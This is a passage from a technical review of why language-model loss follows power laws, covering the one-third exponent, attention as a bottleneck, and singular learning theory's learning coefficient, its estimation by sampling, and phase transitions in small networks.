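One-pass training alone does not determine the exponent. In the linear models of Lin and colleagues, the kernel spectrum sets it, and *Neural Quadratic Forms* derives the exponent for training time from the spectrum of the data. In Liu and colleagues' theory, the softmax sets the exponent, which was still 1/3 when they trained their one-layer network on data with power-law structure.

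Their derivation assumes that the network has already learned the right relative scores and only has to enlarge them. In *A Boundary-Layer Mechanism for One-Third Scaling in Online Softmax Classification*, Kühn, Thelge and Rosenow (2026) dropped this assumption and included the noise from small batches. They obtained the same exponent for a one-layer classifier when each example's label is certain. They also warn that uncertain labels can hide the law, which is a concern for text, where several tokens could often come next.

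The law also holds only while s is large but well below the teacher's spread. To apply it to language, Liu and colleagues treated the scores as independent and normally distributed. Under that assumption, the law starts at a spread of about 4.6, and matching the entropy of text, which they took to be at most 1.69 nats, requires a spread of at least 6.9. If 6.9 is the true target, s can grow by a factor of only 1.5, which takes about 3.4 times as much training. Some tokens are far more predictable than average, which would extend this range, but the output layer alone seems unlikely to produce a power law over several orders of magnitude.

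### Attention as the bottleneck

Measurements of the Pythia models also suggest that the output layer does not set the exponent. The spread of the models' output scores grew at about the predicted rate and then stopped growing, while the loss kept falling as roughly τ^(−1/3). Liu and colleagues attributed the later improvement to parameters changing direction instead of growing, but their theory does not give an exponent for improvement of that kind.

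Liu, Kangaslahti and Gore (2026), in *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate*, proposed a different bottleneck, the softmax that a transformer's attention heads use to weight earlier tokens. In simulations of a network with two softmax functions, the loss fell as τ^(−1/3) if either had to learn peaked distributions. In the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model, the scores inside some attention heads were still growing at about the predicted rate late in training, after the output scores had stopped growing.

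They then trained a 160-million-parameter model to match the output scores of an already trained model, which removed the output softmax from the loss. The spread of the output scores levelled off, but the scores in some attention heads kept growing, and the last part of the loss curve still had an exponent near 1/3. This is the most informative evidence for the mechanism because the experiment measured what happened inside the network as well as the slope of the loss. It rules out the output softmax as the only bottleneck, but it does not prove that attention causes the slow fall in loss. A stronger test would change the attention heads so that their scores no longer had to grow, and check whether the loss fell faster.

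### From training time to data

In one-pass training, τ is proportional to D if the batch size, peak learning rate and shape of the schedule stay the same, so the loss term becomes c_D / D^(1/3).

But developers often change these settings as they scale up. Liu and Gore give the general relation as D ∝ τB/η, where B is the batch size and η the peak learning rate. If B grows as √D and η grows as √B, then τ grows only as D^(3/4), and the data exponent is 1/4. With a schedule in which the learning rate falls as one over the square root of the step number, τ grows as √D and the data exponent is 1/6. But Kühn and colleagues found that such a schedule raises the exponent for the share of examples classified wrongly from 1/3 to 5/12.

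The theory therefore fixes the exponent for training time, but it gives a data exponent of 1/3 only under particular training settings. Liu and colleagues suggest that differences in those settings may explain why Hoffmann and colleagues' original value was 0.28.

### Width and depth

The other two terms describe limits on model size. A network represents each feature of the text as a direction in a space with m dimensions. Networks seem to represent far more features than they have dimensions, a condition called superposition, so the directions cannot all be at right angles and the features interfere with one another. The squared overlap between two random directions averages 1/m, which gives the width term. Liu reports in *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy* that the overlap between token representations shrinks as models get wider, with no sign of levelling off.

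The depth term comes from assuming that layers make similar small corrections whose errors partly average out, leaving an error proportional to 1/ℓ. The number of parameters, N, is about 12m²ℓ. Under this formula, it is best to grow width and depth in proportion, and both terms then fall as N^(−1/3).

### How strong is the evidence from the fits?

With all the exponents fixed at their theoretical values, Liu and Gore's formula fits the Pythia, Chinchilla and Farseer runs well. This is weak evidence on its own, because the floor can compensate for a wrong exponent. With their Chinchilla coefficient, the data term falls from 0.63 nats at 5 billion tokens to 0.14 at 500 billion. A curve with an exponent of 0.28 and a floor 0.05 nats lower matches both ends and differs by at most about 0.014 nats in between. That gap is smaller than the typical variation between random seeds, although averaging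 over many runs can reveal smaller differences.

Fits in which the exponent is free to vary are more informative.

| Runs | Data left out | Fitted exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, four models, against training time | First one or two checkpoints | 0.31 to 0.37 |
| Chinchilla, Liu | All but about 200 runs with the lowest loss | 0.30 ± 0.01 |
| Chinchilla, Liu and Gore | 10 runs with the least data | 0.34 ± 0.01 |
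| Farseer, Liu and Gore | 80 of 404 runs, those with the highest loss | 0.349 ± 0.009 |

All these values are close to 1/3, but the stated errors are too small. Besiroglu and colleagues' fit to the same Chinchilla data gave 0.37, so the estimates range from 0.30 to 0.37 depending on the formula and the runs left out. Liu and Gore also chose how many runs to exclude by minimising the uncertainty of the fit with fixed exponents, which favours runs that agree with the theory. They used the same selection when they let the exponents vary.

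*On the origin of neural scaling laws* fits a separate curve to the Chinchilla runs for each model size. Most of the exponents are between 0.3 and 0.6, with an average of 0.41. The separate curves fit the data better than the joint formula, though they have many more adjustable constants.

The Pythia result has a different weakness, because each curve comes from checkpoints of a single run with a falling learning rate. Tissue and Wang needed a separate term for the drop in loss that a falling learning rate causes, but a theory in which loss depends only on τ has no such term. The drop comes when τ is growing slowly, so it could make the fitted exponent too large. Kaplan and colleagues' exponent for a very similar quantity, training steps, is more than twice as large, at 0.76. They estimated each model's final loss from a formula with no irreducible loss, which may explain some of the disagreement.

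The fits show that 1/3 is a reasonable summary of the exponent for large models trained on broad collections of text. They are much weaker evidence on whether the exponent depends on the data, because testing this would require corpora with very different statistics. The closest check is on computer code, where the fitted exponents fell on both sides of 1/3.

### Is pretraining limited by steps or by data?

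Liu and Gore conclude that pretraining is limited by the number of training steps rather than by the supply of unique text. They argue that once a corpus is large and varied enough to give accurate gradients, a developer can keep lowering the loss by training longer, possibly on the same text. If so, the limited stock of human writing would be less of a problem.

Experiments on repeated data support this for the first few epochs, but after that repeated tokens lose their value. If only steps mattered, training for 8 epochs instead of one would cut the training term by 50%, and 64 epochs would cut it by 75%. Under Muennighoff and colleagues' two estimates of the value of repeated tokens, the cut would be 35% to 47% at 8 epochs and 36% to 60% at 64. Neither estimate includes the harm from overfitting. Steps therefore seem to limit pretraining at first, and unique data seems to limit it later.

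### Power laws from random walks

The random-walk experiments in *On the origin of neural scaling laws* are separate evidence that the loss can follow a power law when the data has none. In the simplest experiment, a two-layer transformer was trained to predict the next point in walks on a graph of 8,192 points, joined at random by about 50,000 links. Each step of a walk went to a randomly chosen neighbour. A power law in dataset size fit the loss with a squared error 24 times smaller than that of the best exponential curve.

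However, the exponent was about 0.75, not 1/3. It was also lower for data closer to language:

| Training sequences | Average data exponent |
|---|---|
| Random walks on 8,192 points | 0.75 |
| Text in which each token depends only on the previous one | 0.55 |
| Text generated by a one-layer transformer | 0.47 |
| Text generated by a two-layer transformer | 0.46 |
| Educational web pages | 0.51 |

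These results support Liu and Gore's claim that a power law can arise without power-law data, but the exponent still varies with the data. The random walks may not be a fair test of the one-third law, because they have a fixed set of points and no continuous range of close calls. The web-page result is stronger evidence against that law because it comes from one-pass training with a fitted floor. The networks had only two layers and took inputs of at most 100 tokens, so larger models could behave differently, but a universal exponent should not depend on such details.

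### Do the two sides measure the same thing?

The exponents that Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues predicted from language statistics, 0.185 for TinyStories and 0.141 for WikiText, look incompatible with 1/3. But their experiments differ from the setting of Liu and Gore's theory in two important ways. They trained repeatedly on a fixed corpus, for 8 to 20 epochs in most cases, and tuned the settings for the lowest test loss, while the theory describes one-pass training. They also fitted the total loss without subtracting a floor, while the theory describes the excess above a floor.

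Earlier measurements on general text help to separate the two differences.

| | No floor subtracted | Floor subtracted |
|---|---|---|
| One pass | About 0.06 (slope of the Chinchilla fits from 5 to 100 billion tokens) | 0.28 to 0.37 (Chinchilla) |
| Fixed corpus, repeated training | 0.095 (Kaplan and colleagues) | 0.23 to 0.24 (Kim and colleagues) |

The corpora and ranges of data differ, but subtracting a floor changes the exponent far more than changing the training method does.

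The training method cannot explain the gap. Repeated training on a corpus can always be stopped after one pass, so its best result is never worse than the one-pass result on the same corpus. With the same network and loss floor, its excess loss therefore cannot fall more slowly in the long run as the corpus grows. If one-pass training has an exponent of 1/3, repeated training must have an exponent of at least 1/3.

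The floor could explain the gap. A true exponent of 1/3 would be measured as 0.185 if the excess over the floor were 56% of the total loss, and as 0.141 if it were 42%. But the curve would then bend noticeably, with the slope falling from 0.24 to 0.12 over a hundredfold range of data centred on a slope of 0.185. The TinyStories curve does flatten, but the limit on context length could be the reason. Subtracting a floor would also change the prediction, because it would raise γ. For the predicted data exponent to be 1/3, γ would have to rise from 0.325 to about 0.59 for TinyStories and from 0.265 to about 0.63 for WikiText.

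Liu and Gore suggest another reconciliation, in which language statistics set the exponent early in training, while predictions are still fairly flat, and the softmax sets it once predictions become peaked. This does not fit the experiments well. The networks trained for many epochs, and simple stories are probably more predictable than web text, so the networks' predictions should already have been peaked.

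### An experiment to separate them

The clearest test would use artificial languages, whose entropy can be calculated exactly, so researchers wouldn't have to estimate the loss floor. They could build two languages with very different values of γ/(2β), such as 0.15 and 0.6, and train the same large transformer on each for one pass, with the same batch size and shape of learning-rate schedule. Both languages would need peaked predictions and plenty of close calls, since the one-third law depends on them.

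| What sets the exponent | Language with γ/(2β) = 0.15 | Language with γ/(2β) = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Training procedure | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Language statistics | 0.15 | 0.6 |
| Whichever is slower | 0.15 | 0.33 |

With a hundred times more data, the excess loss would shrink by a factor of 2 at an exponent of 0.15, 4.6 at 0.33 and 16 at 0.6. These differences are too large for random variation to obscure. Training for several epochs on the same tokens would then show whether the number of training steps or the amount of data had limited the loss. If steps were the limit in the second language, extra epochs should move its exponent from 0.33 towards 0.6.

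The same comparison on real text would need corpora as different as children's stories and computer code. Researchers could avoid estimating the loss floor by subtracting the losses at neighbouring dataset sizes, as Li and colleagues do.

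## What does singular learning theory prove about learning from data?

Singular learning theory derives the learning curve from the model, in particular from how many of its parameter settings fit the data almost equally well. The explanations so far start from the data or the training procedure instead. Sumio Watanabe has developed the theory since about 2001 with tools from algebraic geometry, the study of shapes defined by equations. The theorems concern Bayesian learning, which averages over all parameter settings instead of choosing one.

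### Learning as a weighted average

A Bayesian learner starts with a prior, φ(w), which is a probability distribution over parameter settings w chosen before seeing any data. After n examples, it gives each setting a weight of

p(w | data) ∝ φ(w) e^(−nL_n(w))

where L_n(w) is the setting's average loss on those examples. These weights form the posterior distribution. To predict the next example, the learner averages the predictions of all the settings, using the posterior as weights. If one setting's average loss is 0.01 nats lower than another's, its relative weight grows by a factor of 2.7 after 100 examples and about 22,000 after 1,000.

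The sum of the unnormalized weights, Z(n) = ∫ φ(w) e^(−nL_n(w)) dw, is the probability that the model as a whole assigns to the data. Its negative logarithm is the free energy, F(n). The free energy is high if even the best setting fits poorly, or if only a tiny share of settings fit well.

### Valleys and crossings instead of a bowl

Classical theory assumes that different parameter settings give different predictions, and that the loss surface curves upwards in every direction from the best setting, like a bowl. Statisticians call models that meet these assumptions regular and all others singular. Neural networks are singular, as are most models with layers or hidden variables.

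A network with two parameters is enough to show why. It multiplies its input x by b, then multiplies the result by a, so its output is abx. Suppose that the true answer is cx plus normally distributed noise with a variance of 1, and that x² averages 1. The expected excess loss is then

K(a, b) = ½(ab − c)²

If c = 1, every setting with ab = 1 is perfect, including (1, 1), (2, ½) and (−4, −¼). These settings form two curved valleys. The loss is zero along the bottom of each valley and rises on either side, so no amount of data can distinguish between the settings along the bottom.

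If c = 0, the loss is ½a²b², which is zero whenever a or b is zero. The best settings now form two lines that cross at the origin. At the crossing, all the second derivatives are zero, so the loss is not bowl-shaped there. Adding a nonlinear function such as tanh between the two multiplications doesn't remove the crossing, because a hidden unit with an output weight of zero contributes nothing, whatever its input weight.

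The classical formulas approximate the loss using its second derivatives, then divide by the determinant of the matrix those derivatives form. They fail in a valley or at a crossing because that determinant is zero there. *DSLT 1. The RLCT Measures the Effective Dimension of Neural Networks* explains that counting only the curved directions gives the right dimension for valleys but not in general. At the crossing, this count would be zero, even though the loss rises as a and b move away from zero together.

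### Measuring degeneracy by volume

Watanabe's replacement for the parameter count measures how much of the parameter space is nearly optimal. Let V(ε) be the volume of settings with an excess loss below ε. As ε shrinks,

V(ε) ≈ constant × ε^λ × (ln 1/ε)^(m−1)

The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, and m, a whole number called the multiplicity, determines whether there is a logarithm.

With one parameter w and an excess loss of w², the values of w with excess loss at most ε lie between −√ε and √ε. This interval has length 2ε^(1/2), so λ = 1/2. With an excess loss of w⁴, the interval runs from −ε^(1/4) to ε^(1/4), so λ = 1/4.

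The crossing takes one more step. Suppose that the loss is w₁²w₂² and that both parameters lie between −1 and 1. The settings within ε satisfy |w₁w₂| < √ε. For w₁ between 0 and √ε, every w₂ qualifies. For larger w₁, w₂ has to be smaller than √ε/w₁. The area in one quarter of the square is therefore

√ε + ∫ √ε/w₁ dw₁ = √ε (1 + ½ ln 1/ε)

where the integral runs from √ε to 1. This gives λ = 1/2 and m = 2. The table compares these losses with an ordinary bowl and with an example from Furman and Lau (2024), in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, in the last row.

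| Excess loss | Half the number of parameters | λ | Share of settings within 0.0001 | Share within 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w² | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1% | 0.1% |
| w⁴ | 1/2 | 1/4 | 10% | 3.2% |
| w₁² + w₂² | 1 | 1 | 0.008% | 0.00008% |
| w₁²w₂² | 1 | 1/2, with a logarithm | 5.6% | 0.8% |
| w₁²w₂⁴ | 1 | 1/4 | 19% | 6.2% |

For a regular model with d parameters, λ is d/2. For a singular model it is smaller, if the prior gives some weight to the singular settings. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) describes λ as the number of extra bits needed to specify the nearly optimal settings each time the tolerated error halves. This is one bit for a two-dimensional bowl and a quarter of a bit for w₁²w₂⁴.

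When the loss is a product of powers, as in the last two rows, each parameter raised to the power 2k contributes a candidate value of 1/(2k) for λ. The smallest candidate is λ, and the number of parameters that tie for it is m. Most losses are not products, but a theorem that Heisuke Hironaka proved in 1964 guarantees that a change of coordinates can turn any analytic loss (one that equals its own power series) into a product near its minimum. If the new loss contains a coordinate u raised to the power 2k, and the change of coordinates multiplies volumes by u^h, the candidate from u is (h + 1)/(2k).

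For example, setting w₁ = u and w₂ = uv turns w₁² + w₂² into u²(1 + v²). The factor in brackets is never zero, so it doesn't affect λ. The factor u² gives k = 1, and the change of variables multiplies areas by |u|, which gives h = 1. So λ = 1, which matches the value from the area of a circle.

### The free energy formula

The volume law leads directly to a formula for the free energy. After n examples, a setting whose excess loss is 10/n has a weight e^(−10), or about 0.00005, relative to the best setting, while one whose excess loss is 0.1/n has a relative weight of 0.9. The posterior therefore covers roughly the settings within 1/n of the best, and their volume is proportional to n^(−λ)(ln n)^(m−1). Multiplying by the weight of the best setting, e^(−nL(w₀)), and taking the negative logarithm gives

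F(n) = nL(w₀) + λ ln n − (m − 1) ln ln n + bounded terms

where w₀ is a best setting. The first term measures fit and the second measures complexity. In a regular model the second term is (d/2) ln n, the penalty in the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which statisticians often use to choose between models.

This argument treats the loss on the sample as if it were the expected loss. The proof, reviewed in *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics* (Watanabe, 2022), has to control the difference between the two. It assumes that the examples are independent draws from one fixed distribution, the parameters lie in a bounded region, the loss is analytic, and the prior behaves well near the best settings. The shape of the prior then affects only the bounded terms, unless the prior is zero at the singular settings. Jeffreys' prior, a common default in statistics, is zero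 there, and it raises λ to at least d/2.

The assumption most likely to fail is a limit on the variance of each parameter setting's excess loss, which is its loss on a single example minus the best setting's loss on that example. The mean square of the excess loss must be at most a constant times its mean. This holds if some parameter setting reproduces the true distribution exactly, or if the model is regular. It can fail for a singular model that cannot represent the true distribution, and the free energy then grows differently. Language models are probably singular models of this kind, since no parameter setting is likely to match the distribution of human text exactly.

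Drton and Plummer (2013), in *A Bayesian information criterion for singular models*, tested the formula on a mixture of two bell curves, with three parameters for the two centres and the share of data from each. They simulated 200 datasets at each of several sizes from 50 to 100 examples. When the data came from two separate curves, they estimated λ from the growth of the free energy as 1.49, against a theoretical value of 1.5, which is half the number of parameters. When the data came from a single curve, the estimate was 0.81, against a theoretical value of 0.75. The theoretical value is lower in this case because the model can produce the same single curve either with two identical centres or with a share of zero for one of them.

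So λ depends on the true distribution as well as the model, and it can change abruptly. If the two true centres differ by any amount, λ is 1.5, but if the difference is small enough, distinguishing two curves from one would take an enormous dataset. With less data, the model would behave as if λ were lower. The formula holds as n grows without limit, but it does not show how large n has to be.

### From free energy to expected error

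The probability that a Bayesian learner gives to example n + 1, after seeing the first n, is Z(n + 1)/Z(n). Taking the negative logarithm and averaging over datasets gives an exact relation:

expected loss on a new example = average F(n + 1) − average F(n)

Substituting the free energy formula gives

L(w₀) + λ ln((n + 1)/n) ≈ L(w₀) + λ/n

The expected excess loss is therefore λ/n. The ln ln n term changes this by only about (m − 1)/(n ln n), which is negligible as n grows. Subtracting two approximate formulas isn't quite a proof, because the neglected terms could change by more than 1/n from one example to the next, but Watanabe also derives the result directly from the posterior.

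This is the classical result, d/(2n), with λ in place of d/2. The learning coefficient changes the height of the curve but not its steepness. For a fixed model, the data exponent is always 1 once n is large enough, which is far above the exponents measured in language models.

A linear network that predicts five outputs from three inputs through three hidden units has 24 parameters, so its classical excess loss after 1,000 examples is 12/1,000, or 0.012 nats. Some of these parameters are redundant, because the network's output depends on them only through a 5 × 3 matrix. Counting that matrix's 15 entries instead gives 0.0075 nats. But if one hidden unit is enough to represent the true relation, λ is 11/2 and the excess loss is only 0.0055 nats. The classical formula with 24 parameters would require about 2,200 examples to reach that loss.

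The result applies to the average prediction of all the settings in the posterior. For a regular model, choosing the single setting with the lowest training loss works about equally well when data are plentiful. For a singular model it works less well, because it picks whichever setting in a valley of equally good ones best fits the noise. This worsens overfitting, so Watanabe recommends Bayesian averaging for singular models. A network trained by gradient descent is a single setting, so the theorem doesn't prove that its error follows λ/n.

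### Known values of λ

Reduced-rank regression, the statistical name for a linear network with one hidden layer, was among the first network models to be solved completely. Drton and Plummer use a formula by Miki Aoyagi and Watanabe to list the values for three inputs and five outputs. The rank in the table is the smallest number of hidden units that could represent the true relation.

| Hidden units | Half the number of parameters | λ, true rank 0 | λ, true rank 1 | λ, true rank 2 | λ, true rank 3 |
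|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3/2 | 7/2 | – | – |
| 2 | 8 | 3 | 9/2 | 6 | – |
| 3 | 12 | 9/2 | 11/2 | 13/2 | 15/2 |

When the truth is simpler, a large network has more ways to represent it and a lower λ. The values of λ also explain BIC's known tendency to select too few hidden units. With three hidden units, a true rank of 1 and 1,000 examples, BIC's complexity penalty is 7.5 × ln 1,000, even after the redundant parameters are removed, but the correct penalty is 5.5 × ln 1,000. BIC therefore understates the probability that the model gives to the data by a factor of about 1,000², or a million. Correcting the penalty is awkward because it depends on the true rank, which the statistician is trying to find. Drton and Plummer solve this by averaging over the possible ranks, weighting each by its probability given the data.

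*Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory* (Aoyagi, 2025) gives the formula for linear networks of any depth. The next table applies it to networks with ten units in every layer and no bias terms.

| Weight matrices | Parameters | Half the number of parameters | λ, true output always zero | λ, true rank 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | 200 | 100 | 37.5 | 50 |
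| 5 | 500 | 250 | 30 | 50 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 500 | 27.5 | 50 |

All four networks can represent the same functions. Adding layers multiplies the number of parameters but never raises λ, and it lowers λ when the true function is simpler than the network allows. With ten matrices and a true output of zero, the excess loss after 10,000 examples is 0.00275 nats, while an estimate based on the parameter count gives 0.05. In this case, a heavily overparametrized model doesn't need more data than a small one, at least with Bayesian learning.

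Results for nonlinear networks are more limited. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (Kurumadani, 2026) derives an upper limit on λ for networks with one hidden layer. Suppose a network has one input, one output and 100 hidden tanh units, and the true output is always zero. The limit on 2λ is then the number of terms of 1 + 3 + 5 + … that can be added without exceeding 100, the number of input weights. These terms are the powers of x in the series for tanh. The first ten add up to 100, so λ is at most 5. The network has 200 parameters, so the classical value would be 100. With a single input, the limit agrees with the exact values known from earlier work, but with more inputs it can be higher than the true value.

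Researchers still lack a general method for computing λ exactly. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) gives an algorithm for any polynomial loss in two parameters, but language models have far more parameters than that. For large networks, researchers estimate λ by sampling parameters near a trained solution.

### Jumps between regions

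A network's parameter space usually contains several regions with good solutions, and each has its own lowest loss L_k and its own learning coefficient λ_k. Watanabe (2024), in *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework*, shows that the overall free energy is close to that of the best region:

F(n) ≈ the smallest value of nL_k + λ_k ln n over all regions k

A region's share of the posterior is proportional to e^(−F_k), where F_k is its free energy. With little data, a simple region with a fairly high loss can hold most of the probability. But a higher loss adds to the free energy in proportion to n, while complexity adds only in proportion to ln n, so a more accurate region eventually holds most of the probability, however complex it is. The change is abrupt because the shares depend exponentially on the free energy. In a regular model, the posterior instead narrows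 around one setting.

*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau et al., 2023) checks this in a small network that compresses six inputs into two numbers and reconstructs the inputs from those numbers. Only one input is active at a time. The network represents each input as an arrow in a plane, and in its good solutions the arrows point to the corners of a regular polygon. The pentagon solution represents five inputs and leaves out the sixth, while the hexagon solution represents all six.

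The network has 12 weights and 6 biases. Rotating all the arrows together doesn't change the loss, which leaves 17 directions that matter, so the hexagon's λ is 17/2, or 8.5. In the pentagon, the two weights and one bias of the ignored input can also vary freely, so λ is 14/2, or 7. The pentagon's loss is 0.06874 and the hexagon's is 0.04819. Leaving out the smaller terms, the two free energies are equal when

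(0.06874 − 0.04819) n = (8.5 − 7) ln n

which gives n ≈ 445. At 100 examples, the hexagon's better fit is worth 2.1 nats and its extra complexity costs 6.9, so the pentagon is about 130 times as probable. At 1,000 examples, the fit is worth 20.6 nats and the complexity costs 10.4, and the hexagon is about 27,000 times as probable.

The leading terms give only a rough location for the jump. The losses above are squared errors, but the likelihood that Chen and colleagues define uses half the squared error, which would move the crossing to about 1,010 examples. The bounded terms, which differ between regions, can also shift it. The team itself used the free energy formula to predict a jump at about 600. When they sampled from the posterior, using ten datasets at each size, the jump from pentagon to hexagon came between 600 and 700 examples. This is good evidence that the formula can work at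 realistic sample sizes, although it covers only one jump in a network with 18 parameters, and the team warns against reading much into the results below 400 examples.

The region that holds most of the posterior isn't always the one that predicts best. Within a region, the expected loss is about L_k + λ_k/n, so the hexagon should predict better than the pentagon once n exceeds 1.5/0.02055, or 73. By the same rough calculation, the posterior doesn't move to the hexagon until n reaches 445. Between 73 and 445 examples, a Bayesian learner would mostly use the less accurate solution. The posterior moves later because the free energy adds up the losses on all the examples, including the early ones, on which the more complex solution did worse.

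*You Are What You Eat* (2025) describes a consequence for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as their designers intend. Even if the training data specify the intended behaviour perfectly, a learner with too few examples could settle on a simpler solution that behaves differently.

That conclusion assumes that trained networks make the same trade-off as a Bayesian learner, which nobody has proved. A Bayesian posterior can move between distant regions of parameter space as n grows, whereas gradient descent moves in small steps and may never reach the other region. Chen and colleagues did not see the jump from pentagon to hexagon in ordinary training, but they did see other jumps in which loss fell and estimated complexity rose. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) found signs of a similar trade-off in transformers and attributed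 it to an "as-yet-unknown principle" that links loss and λ to the path of training.

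## What do measurements of degeneracy in real networks show?

Nobody can calculate λ exactly for the networks people use, so Lau and colleagues devised a way to estimate it for an individual trained network. The estimate, λ̂, changes when a network learns something new, and it separates simple solutions from complex ones. But researchers can rarely check whether its absolute value is correct, and nearly all experiments track λ̂ over training time or across tasks, not across dataset sizes.

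### Estimating λ by sampling

The method starts from a trained network with parameters w* and samples other settings nearby. If the loss barely rises as the parameters move, many settings are nearly as good as w*, so λ is low. The estimate is

λ̂ = nβ × [average of L_n(w) over the samples − L_n(w*)]

where L_n is the average loss on n training examples. The sampler visits each setting w with a probability proportional to

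e^(−nβL_n(w) − (γ/2)|w − w*|²)

The constant β is an inverse temperature, so lowering it lets the sampler move to points with higher loss. The constant γ pulls the sampler back towards w*.

The formula follows from the volume law. If the volume of settings with an excess loss below x is proportional to x^λ, the volume with an excess loss close to x is proportional to x^(λ−1). The sampler weights these settings by e^(−nβx), so leaving aside γ and the logarithmic factor, the average excess loss is

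∫ x^λ e^(−nβx) dx / ∫ x^(λ−1) e^(−nβx) dx = λ/(nβ)

Multiplying by nβ gives λ.

Lau and colleagues use β = 1/ln n, following a theorem by Watanabe. Setting β to 1 would give the ordinary Bayesian posterior, but chance features of the training sample would then affect the result about as much as λ does. The smaller β makes the rise in loss ln n times larger, so the chance features matter less. With a million examples, nβ is about 72,000, and a network with a λ of 1,000 would show an average rise of 0.014 nats.

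Lau and colleagues draw the samples with a noisy form of gradient descent called stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics. Each step is an ordinary training step plus a slight pull towards w* and some random noise, so it takes about as much compute as an ordinary step. However, using small batches removes the mathematical guarantee that the samples follow the right distribution, so the method needs testing.

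The pull towards w* also affects what λ̂ counts. Suppose that moving a distance x in some direction raises the loss by ½ax². That direction adds

½ × nβa / (nβa + γ)

to λ̂. With a million examples and γ = 1, the contribution is 0.49 if a is 0.001, 0.21 if a is 0.00001 and 0.004 if a is 0.0000001. The exact λ would count each of these directions as 1/2. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025), which proposes a rival measure of volume, criticizes the pull as ad hoc and adds that the sampler needs many passes through the data to settle.

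### Checks against known values

Deep linear networks provide the best test because Aoyagi's formula gives their λ exactly. Furman and Lau generated networks with random depths and widths and gave about half of the weight matrices a random rank. Their estimates of λ were close to the theoretical values in networks of up to 100 million parameters, including when the starting point came from ordinary training instead of the known solution. They also compared the sampler with a slower one that uses all the data at every step, and on a small nonlinear network the two agreed almost exactly for datasets of 100 to 100,000 examples.

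Another check uses a symmetry of ReLU networks. Multiplying one layer's parameters by a constant and dividing the next layer's weights by it leaves the output unchanged, so λ should not change either. Furman and Lau varied the constant over eight orders of magnitude, and λ̂ stayed the same. But they had to adjust the sampler's step sizes by hand using the constant they had chosen, which nobody could do for an ordinary trained network.

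The estimator does worse when the loss is extremely flat. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* compares its estimates with exact values in two-parameter models. The sampler always underestimated λ, by 10% in the simplest model (0.68 instead of 0.75) and by 75% in one of the deepest (0.006 instead of about 0.024). A λ of 0.024 describes a loss about as flat as w⁴⁰. These tests used one fixed set of sampler settings, so better tuning might reduce the errors.

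In *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, Lakkapragada (2025) varied the difficulty of several small problems. For linear networks that compress 100 inputs into r numbers and expand them again, the theoretical value is λ = 100r − 0.5r². The estimates followed 87r − 0.43r², which has the right form but is roughly 13% too low. For nonlinear networks that compress and reconstruct data, λ̂ rose almost perfectly linearly with the dimension of the data, but there is no theoretical value to compare it with.

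The measurements departed most clearly from theory for the simplest model, a polynomial. Lakkapragada fitted polynomials to 500 examples, with degrees up to about 1,000. A polynomial is a regular model, so λ should be about half its degree, but the estimates were lower, especially when the inputs covered a narrow range. Lakkapragada suggests that restricting the inputs makes the model singular, because different coefficients could then give the same function. This explanation cannot be right, because two different polynomials never agree on a whole interval.

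A likelier explanation is that the high powers have almost no effect on the loss. If the inputs lie between −0.5 and 0.5, x¹⁰ is never more than 0.001. With 500 examples and γ = 1, as in Lakkapragada's experiment, the formula above gives the coefficient of x¹⁰ a contribution to λ̂ of less than 0.00001 instead of 1/2. Above degree 500, there are also too few examples to determine all the coefficients. So λ̂ in this experiment measured how many coefficients the data could determine, which was far fewer than the model had.

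### Stages in transformer training

In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) measured λ̂ throughout the training of a two-layer language model with about 3 million parameters. They marked a boundary wherever the λ̂ curve briefly levelled off, then looked for changes in the model between boundaries.

| Training steps | What changed in the model |
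|---|---|
| 0 to 900 | It learned which tokens tend to follow each token |
| 900 to 6,500 | It learned common sequences of three or four tokens and began to use word order |
| 6,500 to 8,500 | Some attention heads began to look at the previous token |
| 8,500 to 17,000 | Other heads began to find earlier uses of the current token and predict what followed them |
| After 17,000 | The team found no significant change |

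The heads in the third and fourth stages work together as an induction circuit. If a text has mentioned "Dr Okafor", the circuit helps the model predict "Okafor" the next time "Dr" appears. The order of the stages fits theories in which networks learn common, short-range patterns first. Training with other random seeds produced similar stages.

λ̂ did not always rise as the model learned more. It fell during the third stage, and it fell for much longer in a second transformer, which had about 50,000 parameters and learned to infer linear rules from examples in its input. That network's λ̂ dropped between steps 40,000 and 320,000. Over the same period, many weights in its final normalization layer shrank to zero, so other parameters stopped affecting the output. Hoogland and colleagues think this explains part of the fall.

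Singular learning theory usually describes jumps in the opposite direction, to solutions with a lower loss and a higher λ. A fall in λ at constant loss would also reduce the free energy, but Hoogland and colleagues consider a full explanation an open problem. Their evidence is correlational, since they observed λ̂ and the model's behaviour changing together but did not intervene on either.

### Memorizing and generalizing solutions

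Some tasks have one solution that memorizes the training examples and another that works on new ones. A standard example is modular addition, in which a network adds two numbers and gives the remainder after division by a prime number. Networks often memorize the training sums quickly, then learn the general rule abruptly after much more training on the same data. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

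λ̂ distinguishes the two kinds of solution. Lakkapragada cites an earlier experiment in which it grew in proportion to p in networks that had learned the rule. In networks trained on a random table of answers, which they could only memorize, it grew roughly as p². This makes sense because the number of separate sums to memorize also grows as p².

Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, derived exact values for networks whose hidden units square their inputs. For modular addition with K hidden units, a typical solution has

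λ = K(3p − 1)/2

as long as K is not too large. With p = 53 and 100 hidden units, λ is 7,900, barely below the classical value of 7,950. The only saving comes from one redundant scale per hidden unit. If just 20 distinct units do all the work, the same formula gives 1,580, although this requires the unused units to add nothing, and in linear networks unused units do raise λ.

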